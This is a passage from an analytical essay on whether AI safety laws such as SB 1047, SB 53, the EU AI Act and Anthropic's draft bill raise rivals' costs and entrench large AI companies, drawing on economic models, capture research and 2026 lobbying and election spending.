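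Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small rivals that accept whatever price it sets. Suppose a rule raises the rivals' cost of producing one more unit by *c*. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the market price rises by

Δ*p* = *c* / (1 + *ε* / ((1 − *σ*)*ε*ₛ))

where *σ* is the dominant firm's market share, *ε* measures how sharply customers cut back when the price rises, and *ε*ₛ measures how readily the rivals expand when it does. The rule pays for the dominant firm if this price rise is larger than the increase in its own average cost.

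Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, *ε* is 0.5 and *ε*ₛ is 2. A rule that adds $3 to the rivals' cost per unit then raises the price by $2, so the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $2 to its own cost per unit. If customers can easily do without the product, so that *ε* is 2, the price rises by only $1, and the dominant firm gains only if the rule adds less than $1 to its own cost per unit.

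This model focuses on costs that grow with output, as did most of the early theory, according to Hviid and Olczak in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. But many of the costs that worry AI startups are fixed. A safety report, for example, costs about the same to write whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Fixed costs can put a startup out of business or keep anyone from founding it, even though they don't change what a surviving startup spends to serve one more customer.

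A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose the tests, paperwork and lawyers required by a rule cost every company $2 million a year. For a company with revenue of $10 million, that is 20% of revenue, probably more than its whole profit. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.02%.

Lawmakers can change this with a threshold. If the rule applies only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, the costs look like this:

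| Annual revenue | Cost without a threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | nothing |
| $100 million | 2% | nothing |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Among the covered companies, the largest still bears the lightest burden, but the smallest now pays 0.4%, and startups pay nothing. In Yandle's terms, this is a grandfather clause in reverse because it binds established companies and exempts most newcomers.

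A threshold does impose a new cost on companies that grow past it. Suppose a company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit and has just reached the $500 million threshold. If complying costs $2 million a year, the company has to grow to about $520 million in revenue to restore its earlier profit. A startup that doubles its revenue every year would get there in about three weeks. But if complying cost $50 million a year, the company would have to double its revenue to $1 billion, and it might well stay below the threshold or sell itself to a larger rival instead. Whether the threshold matters therefore depends on the cost of compliance, and an opponent who calls a rule ruinous ought to estimate that cost.

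Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with rich investors can train a very powerful model before it has sold anything, and a revenue threshold would not cover it. Lawmakers can instead base the threshold on computing power or spending on training. That would cover the laboratory, but the rule would then apply to a newcomer just as it is trying to catch up. Any threshold leaves some conflict between safety and competition.

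### Which rules keep newcomers out

Some kinds of regulation block entry more than others, a difference people often overlook. Licences are the most dangerous for competition, because an official can refuse one and no amount of spending will get the applicant around the refusal. Each application also gives established companies a chance to object. The airlines that wanted to enter the market between 1938 and 1971 could have met any reasonable safety standard and still had no right to fly the main routes.

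A compulsory audit works more like the $2 million cost, since a newcomer that can pay for it can enter the market. But audits become a higher barrier if only a few firms have the expertise to carry them out and the largest laboratories book most of those firms' time. The barrier also rises if auditors check for particular procedures instead of results. If a rule required a model to withstand skilled attempts to get instructions for a weapon out of it, a small developer could look for a cheap way to pass. But a rule that prescribed a hundred-person testing department would be easy to meet only for companies that already had one.

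Disclosure usually costs less. A company that must publish its safety plan mostly has to describe what it already does, and competitors can learn from the plan. Disclosure could still hurt a startup whose one advantage is a secret technique, or become a serious expense if officials kept asking for longer reports.

It is harder to say whether liability, the rule Verdon favours, would protect the largest companies. Yandle thought that companies with national markets can't build a cartel around the common law, in which judges decide case by case who must pay for harm, because judges are too unpredictable and nobody can write a grandfather clause into their decisions in advance. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) extends this argument to AI. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape any law written specifically for their technology, and he thinks the general law on fraud,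 negligence and contracts can deal with most of what AI does.

Liability can still favour large companies, which can afford years of litigation. A cautious customer may also prefer a supplier that could pay a large claim. Courts mostly act after harm has occurred, and the threat of a claim does little to deter a company if the damage would bankrupt it anyway. Dickinson's preference for general law therefore makes most sense for harms that are common, limited and possible to compensate.

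### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best measured case in the technology industry is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. Most websites rely on outside vendors to show advertisements, host videos or count visitors, and many of these vendors handle personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018. The study's software visited each site repeatedly while appearing to be a user in France, so that the sites would treat it as someone the law protected.

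One week after the deadline, websites were using 15% fewer vendors and were more likely to keep the biggest ones. Market concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. Websites' use of advertising vendors fell by 24%, and concentration among those vendors rose by about 25%.

This happened even though the law didn't require websites to prefer large vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept large vendors because those vendors offered better products or lower legal risk. Exempting vendors below a revenue threshold wouldn't have removed the second motive, because websites would still have worried about being fined themselves. The same could happen with AI. A hospital that is liable for the software it uses may ask an exempt startup for the same paperwork the law requires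 from a large company, or buy from the large company instead.

By the end of 2018, however, websites were using as many vendors as before the law, and the market as a whole was no more concentrated. Advertising was the only category where concentration was still higher, at 6.3% above its earlier level. Vendors of privacy tools had more than doubled their reach, so the law had also created business for some specialists.

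Websites may have returned to their old vendors because they had learned that nobody was enforcing the law, so supporters of regulation can't take the rebound as proof that the harm was temporary. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, and many websites were complying only in part. Vendor use had also been growing for over a decade, and the researchers had no clean comparison group unaffected by the law, so they trust their figures for the first week more than those for the end of the year. The study is good evidence that a sudden and vaguely understood legal risk can push customers towards the largest suppliers, but it doesn't show what ten years of steady enforcement would do.

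Small companies sometimes do better under regulation than they would in an open market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the share fell steadily with size, to 3.8% for the largest. Stigler expected this in any industry with many firms, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The quotas still hurt consumers and kept out newcomers.

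AI startups have some of the same political strength, particularly when large investors lobby for them, so Stigler's theory should apply to those investors too. A venture capital firm that stands to gain from the absence of rules has the same kind of motive as an incumbent that would gain from a licence. It can also find sincere allies, in this case researchers and programmers who believe in open science, so the theory of bootleggers and Baptists applies equally well to a campaign against regulation.

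### Looking for capture in AI policy

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists subtler forms, such as officials depending on industry for expertise, people moving between government and companies, and companies deciding which questions get onto the agenda. AI regulation seems especially vulnerable to the first, because the companies that build frontier models know the most about them.

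In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for one form of this, *information capture*, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that other groups can't match. When an American agency plans a rule or wants advice, it usually invites written comments from the public. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. They used language models to extract the evidence each comment cited, and checked the results against hand-annotated documents.

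In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, which does not fit the fear that they flood regulators with evidence. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. Commenters of all types cited their own work, though a small group of organizations accounted for over half of these self-citations.

So public comments alone probably don't give AI companies control of the information that reaches regulators. The study could not observe private meetings or campaign donations, and it measured what people sent to the agencies, not what the agencies did with it. Earlier research on how agencies respond to comments is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Yackee and others which found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854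 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that even a rule that exactly matches a company's wishes doesn't prove regulatory capture. The company may have persuaded officials with good arguments, or officials may have reached the same view themselves. Showing capture requires evidence that the company's influence moved the rule away from the public interest, and therefore some independent idea of what the public interest was.

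Capture could also weaken regulation, the opposite of what effective accelerationists expect. Tran and colleagues describe work by Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. In that case, the industry uses the language of safety to avoid binding rules. An incumbent might like a licence that keeps out startups, but it might prefer a voluntary standard that it writes and enforces itself. Stigler's theory predicts that companies will try to shape regulation to their advantage, but it gives no general reason to think that the result will be too strict.

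### When the person giving the warning would profit

A company can profit from a rule against a real hazard, as a maker of smoke alarms does when a city requires them in every home. Some critics of AI safety conclude that large companies invented the danger, but this doesn't follow from the claim that those companies would gain from regulation.

The profit motive does make the warning weaker evidence. Someone might think there is a 20% chance that AI poses a risk of catastrophe, then hear the head of an AI company ask for regulation. If executives would be just as likely to ask when there was no risk, the request is not evidence and the estimate should stay at 20%. If they are one and a half times as likely to ask when the risk is real, the estimate should rise to about 27%. The estimate should fall only if a real danger would make executives *less* likely to ask, and a profit motive gives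 no reason to expect that.

Andreessen has a better argument when he tells readers to watch what the people who build and fund AI do, since they keep building something they call dangerous. He suspects they exaggerate the danger to make their work sound more important, and some of them may. But an executive who expects competitors to build the same system anyway could honestly fear it and carry on, so their behaviour doesn't prove they are exaggerating either. People with no AI product to sell also warn of the danger, and executives' profits can't explain why they do.

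To his credit, Andreessen says in the essay that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that everyone's arguments deserve an answer on their merits. He answers the fear of extinction by saying that AI is mathematics and code, isn't alive, and therefore has no goals of its own. This is at least an argument about AI, but it is weak, because a chess program isn't alive either and still reliably takes its opponent's pieces. Safety depends on how a system behaves when it works towards a result, whatever one thinks about its inner life. Andreessen also fully accepts the common worry that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. So by his own account, companies that want protection did not invent all of the danger.

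A real danger doesn't justify every rule proposed to address it. Sulphur from coal damaged people's lungs, and Congress had good reason to limit it. But the scrubber requirement was a bad way to limit it, because even power stations that burned low-sulphur coal had to install the same equipment. A limit on sulphur emissions would have protected the public at least as well, and eastern mining interests would have gained much less from it.

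## What AI safety laws ask for, and who has lobbied for them

Yandle looked for bootleggers in the details of a law, and AI bills can be checked the same way. If large AI companies were using safety rules as a *regulatory moat*, meaning protection they gain because the rules cost their rivals more, the rules should apply to small developers and have the large companies' support. Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for licences fits that description fairly well. Most of the bills since then don't, though a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 comes close.

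### Altman's licence and California's first attempt

On 16 May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He said the rules shouldn't slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects working at a smaller scale. But the agency would still decide who could compete at the frontier, where OpenAI had the most to lose from new competitors.

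OpenAI didn't stick to this position. *TIME* reported a month later that the company had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. By the summer of 2026 he was open to mandatory testing before release, as long as Congress got the details right, according to a reporter's notes that the newsletter writer thezvi reproduces in *AI #179 Part 2*. These changes don't look like a steady plan to use regulation to keep out competitors, although a company may want different rules as its market position changes.

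California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first serious attempt at a binding American law on catastrophic risk from AI. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

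Ordinary startups don't spend $100 million training one model, so the bill didn't directly affect small developers. Its treatment of open models was more worrying. Anyone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning a covered model (training it further for a particular purpose) would have become responsible for the result. Below that amount, the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care over what others made from its weights. Companies can't supervise the people who download their weights, so they might reasonably have stopped publishing them. Many small companies built on models from Meta, the main American publisher of large open-weight models at the time.

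OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a rival laboratory, supported it. Most of the large AI companies did not seem to expect the bill to protect them from competition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought it too narrow. He pointed out that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. A law that followed his reasoning would have put a heavier burden on startups.

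### Europe's broader rules

The EU AI Act also covers much smaller developers. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market has had to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

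A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free licence is exempt from most of the documentation requirements, but still has to provide the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, and few startups use close to that much.

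Europe's law has no revenue threshold, so a small company with an ambitious model has much the same duties as Google. The charge that safety rules protect large companies from smaller competitors therefore fits Europe's law better than California's. The lobbying record supports the charge less well, because OpenAI and the French startup Mistral both tried to soften the European rules. When the European Commission published a voluntary code for complying with them in 2025, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

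### The state laws and the FRONTIER Act

After the veto, Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but dropped the duty to hold back dangerous models. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Only those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

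Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. The final version, which OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed, is close to California's law and takes effect in January 2027. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists Illinois, where the bill was SB 315, with California and New York among the states that have enacted safeguards.

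These laws do little to keep competitors out. A startup below the compute threshold has no duties under SB 53, and the revenue and compute thresholds put the heaviest duties on the richest companies. Even at those companies, disclosure rules of this kind may be too light to change behavior much. In a later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one for its real decisions.

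In July 2026 representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make California and New York's approach federal law. According to thezvi, who warned that he hadn't yet studied the whole bill, it requires safety plans, incident reports and reports on models (including those a company uses only internally), and it would permanently override state law. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would enforce it and could order an emergency shutdown. The full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending.

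The effect of licensing depends on who needs the licence. Licences for developers would let officials decide who may compete, which is how the Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out. Licensing evaluators, the outside experts who check the models, would mostly raise the quality and price of an audit. The FRONTIER Act includes at least evaluator licences, since the journalist Shakeel Hashim criticised Anthropic's rival draft for lacking them.

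| Proposal | Who has to comply | Open models | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licence (2023) | Developers above an unspecified level of capability | Altman wanted to spare small-scale projects | OpenAI's chief executive proposed it |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Covered, with some responsibility for derivatives | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic came to favour it cautiously |
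| EU AI Act | Developers of all general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Partly exempt below 10²⁵ FLOP | OpenAI and Mistral tried to soften it |
| SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same duties as closed models | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers, much as in SB 53 | Same duties as closed models | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version |
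| FRONTIER Act (2026, pending) | Full scheme only for companies with very large revenue and AI spending | Few restrictions in practice, by thezvi's account | Anthropic circulated its own, weaker draft |

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large providers to be able to shut a model down or cut off customers in a crisis. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wrote it to cover only models that a company hosts itself, which exempts open weights because nobody can recall them. As thezvi points out, this favours open models because they lack a safety feature. The bill's revenue test also counts only past revenue, so a new product would start out exempt, however powerful it was.

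### How a narrow law could widen

Critics of these bills reply that today's exemptions may not last. The first analysis of the FRONTIER Act that thezvi came across concluded that the bill wouldn't kill open source, but rejected it because the regulator could move the thresholds.

The worry that a threshold will be lowered over time is reasonable, and laws differ in how they handle it. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ compute threshold itself and can designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold but not the $100 million minimum, which was in the statute. Under SB 53, a state department only recommends changes, and the legislature has to vote on them. People with this worry could ask for a minimum that only legislators can lower, and a law with such a minimum would still bind the leading laboratories.

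A threshold that nobody touches can also widen by itself. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run then costs roughly:

- $14 million for 10²⁵ FLOP
- $140 million for 10²⁶ FLOP
- $1.4 billion for 10²⁷ FLOP

If the price of computing halves every two years, the 10²⁵ run will cost about $3.5 million four years later. These figures leave out staff and failed experiments, but plenty of startups could raise that much. A fixed compute threshold will therefore cover smaller companies over time, which is a good reason to combine it with a test of revenue or spending.

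Laws can also affect open models by imposing duties for modified versions of them, as SB 1047 showed. A law can hold the original developer responsible for what others do with the weights, which discourages publication, or it can hold whoever fine-tunes the model responsible, which burdens small companies. Europe's one-third rule avoids most of the burden on small companies. It is harder for a law meant to prevent catastrophes to avoid discouraging publication, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute.

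New agencies sometimes grow. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railways, and in 1935 it gave the commission power over trucks, the railways' new competitors. Accelerationists fear that an AI agency would extend its control to open models in almost the same way. But the commission needed a new act of Congress to regulate trucks. An agency can also fail by doing nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, thezvi thinks, nobody else could step in if the under secretary had no interest in enforcement, because the states would have lost their own powers.

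### The charge against Anthropic

David Sacks has made the charge of regulatory capture most persistently, nearly always against Anthropic. In October 2025, while he was still President Trump's AI adviser, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He thought the company's lobbying in the states was damaging startups. Freedom Bunker (2026) quotes the accusation in a sympathetic account of his campaign.

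Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that startups were among Anthropic's best customers. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly said rules should spare small companies that aren't working at the frontier. His reply answered the charge for SB 53, but Anthropic then made more ambitious requests. In June 2026, Amodei proposed a new framework for advanced AI in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

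That summer Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) lists Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised the idea. People who believe in regulatory capture would predict such support from the heads of several of the largest AI companies.

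Sacks attacked it in August, saying that "self-regulation" was a cover for a government agency that would test and approve models before release. He called the agency a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, and predicted that it would slow the country down, hand victory to China and become "pure regulatory capture".

He and the investor Gavin Baker also discussed a claim, which Baker had heard second-hand, that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this complete nonsense. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes Amodei's longer reply on X. Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, and that he wanted to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular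 risks. Sacks answered that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

Kahn defended regulation by comparing AI companies with restaurants. Big chains probably find San Francisco's food safety rules easier to follow, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. But a restaurant doesn't need a billion dollars to open, and a city with thousands of restaurants can lose a few to the burden of compliance without much harm, whereas there are so few frontier AI developers that losing even one would matter.

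Sacks's approval queue would hurt different companies depending on who needed approval. If only frontier models needed it, the leaders would wait while everyone behind them caught up, and it is hard to see how that would protect the leaders. But a newcomer that built its first frontier model would also have to wait, with nothing to sell, while established companies kept selling models already approved. An approval body could therefore protect incumbents from the few challengers who get close to them, even if it never affected ordinary startups. A FINRA-style body adds the risk that the industry would help run it.

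### An agreement to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He sums up its plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as outside evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, cooperation between industry and democratic governments on the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety. Altman and Musk reacted favourably. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three days earlier.

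Sacks replied the next day in a post that Townhall (2026) reproduces. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they had a "duopoly" and set the pace themselves. He told them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", or an approval process that would supersede product liability. He also denied that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was independent, saying its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff were too close. He objected to using such evaluators to police companies that weren't at the frontier.

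Sacks is right that either company could slow down without anyone's permission, but a company that waits alone loses customers. Each might therefore be willing to delay a model for three months only if the other did too. They could solve this by making an agreement, though American antitrust law is especially strict about competitors agreeing to hold back what they sell, and two companies with a duopoly would attract more scrutiny than most. In the same post, Sacks said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it". Without some legal protection, that agreement might be the kind of cartel he was warning about.

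Still, giving them an antitrust exemption would be dangerous. Companies that meet to discuss a safe pace could also discuss prices, or agree on a pace that suits them and leaves their rivals behind. Hanley and Rao, who are not accelerationists, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and propose another way to organise safety talks in the meantime. It would be safer for a public regulator to set a limit for everyone, since the companies would then not need a private agreement, but Sacks opposes such a regulator.

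In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) also criticised Amodei. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but didn't think the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he added that METR's monitoring isn't much like bank supervision, because bank supervisors can rely on serious government penalties. Sacks and Karpf both distrust evaluators whom the laboratories invite in, but Karpf wants to give public authorities more power.

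Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that this is now European policy. From 9 December 2026, the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a producer can owe compensation for damage caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless. When the article appeared, Sacks had left his White House job and was chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

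Sacks's use of the word "duopoly" is a problem for the wider accelerationist argument. Congress had passed no federal AI safety law by then, so federal safety rules can't explain how two companies came to dominate the frontier. Townhall agreed with Sacks, but in the same article it called AI one of the most competitive sectors in America.

### Anthropic's own bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test frontier models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation. Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

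To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic's draft takes these numbers from California's law, which uses them to define the risks a company must plan for, but the draft uses them to limit when the government may act. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that a model likely to kill only a few people would not meet the threshold.

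The draft angered some safety advocates. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said it made him "viscerally angry". Hashim complained that evaluators could certify themselves and that blocking a dangerous model would be much harder than under the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, though he also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part overriding state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

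Sacks thought the draft covered too many companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of a post in which he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually catch "most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the point on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) explains that leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times more. OhmyNews' Korean column *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes him as adding that a startup that fine-tuned an open-weight model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

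As "presumably" indicates, he is inferring how the draft would work, and a separate revenue test or a rule like Europe's would change the answer. But his complaint about the number is sound. 10²⁵ was a strange choice if Anthropic wanted to cover only its peers, because SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed a year earlier, sets its threshold ten times higher, and frontier models have grown since then.

Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, which would hurt Anthropic's reputation. A law that covers many companies but places few requirements on the most dangerous models is roughly what an incumbent would want, according to the theory of raising rivals' costs. Small companies would have to pay for evaluations and reports, while the leaders, who already do most of this work, would gain protection from officials who might want to stop a model quickly. This doesn't prove that Anthropic intended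 that result. The company may have kept the old European threshold out of habit, or set strict conditions for shutdowns because Washington had forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks that June.

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei asks for something much stricter. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models and could block a training run as well as a release (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Evaluators inside the laboratories would work like bank supervisors. A qualified agency would also stop models that passed certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei proposes a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their own successors, with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. He wants the federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states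 can add to, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply.

Parekh calls the power over training and release "something close to a license to train", which is similar to what Altman called for in 2023. Whether such a licence would shut out competitors depends on where the capability thresholds lie and whether the agency treats a newcomer as it treats Anthropic. On the same day, OpenAI published an essay that also called for limits on superintelligence, but Parekh notes that it gave the government no role in enforcing them.

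Sacks asked whether Amodei was unaware of what his own lobbyists had been pushing for. It was a fair question about the October draft, which was far weaker on shutdowns than the essay and overrode some state laws the essay would leave in place. He also said the capture "could not be more obvious", but his evidence for this is weaker, because the essay would give the state far more power over Anthropic than the draft did. Some progressives thought even the essay's proposals did too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI altogether.

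Critics also see a selfish motive in the timing, but they disagree about what it is. In September, Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning. In December, the OhmyNews columnist suspected Amodei of wanting everyone to slow down because Google's Gemini 4 was overtaking Anthropic's models. A company might want a pause whether it is ahead or behind, so Anthropic's place in the race is weak evidence of why Amodei asked for one. Anthropic did slow its own work. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on the next one's capabilities.

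### Money on both sides

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections and backed opposing sides. Leading the Future, a *super PAC* (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates), wants light federal regulation. Its backers include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei helped fund, wants stricter rules.

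| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

These figures come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit. Leading the Future's better success rate doesn't mean much, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent $250 million between them, and White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

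The groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. But the fight upset many OpenAI employees, and Brockman, who had given $25 million earlier in the year, dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House.

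The super PACs account for only part of the money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million during the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, Mother Jones reports. Investors in startups can afford to oppose a law they dislike, so it is out of date to describe "Little Tech" as voiceless while powerful incumbents impose rules on it. Public First's money supports part of the capture charge, since a leading laboratory is paying to elect people who want to regulate its industry. But the candidates the group backed included legislators who wrote laws that exempt small developers.

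Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes the result largely to the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual swing against a president's party, so it was not a referendum on AI. But in the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News International, reports that the Republican leader John Thune had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz before the election. Any such bill will need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, and then the signature of a president who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". Until one passes, the main American safety laws for frontier models are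 state laws, and the charge that such laws protect big AI companies from competition fits California's and New York's badly.

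## How AI power concentrates without regulation

Only a few companies build frontier models, even under laws as light as California's and New York's. Given the economics of AI, a few large companies would probably have pulled ahead even if nobody had proposed a safety rule, although rivals have caught up with the leaders more often than one would expect from the economics alone.

### The cost of training a model

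An AI company has to pay for training before it has a single customer, and can then serve each extra customer fairly cheaply. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the industry, describe this as a classic case of *economies of scale*, in which the average cost falls as output grows. If *F* is the fixed cost of training, *v* the cost of serving one customer and *q* the number of customers, the average cost per customer is

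*AC* = *F*/*q* + *v*

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and lasts a year, and each customer costs $50 a year to serve:

| Customers | Training cost per customer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | $1,050 |
| 10 million | $100 | $150 |
| 100 million | $10 | $60 |

The largest company could charge $70 and make $1 billion in profit, while the other two would lose money at any price near that. A small company could survive with a cheaper, specialised model, but not by training the same kind of model as the leader. The leader can also sell one model for many purposes, from checking code to planning holidays, which spreads the training cost further.

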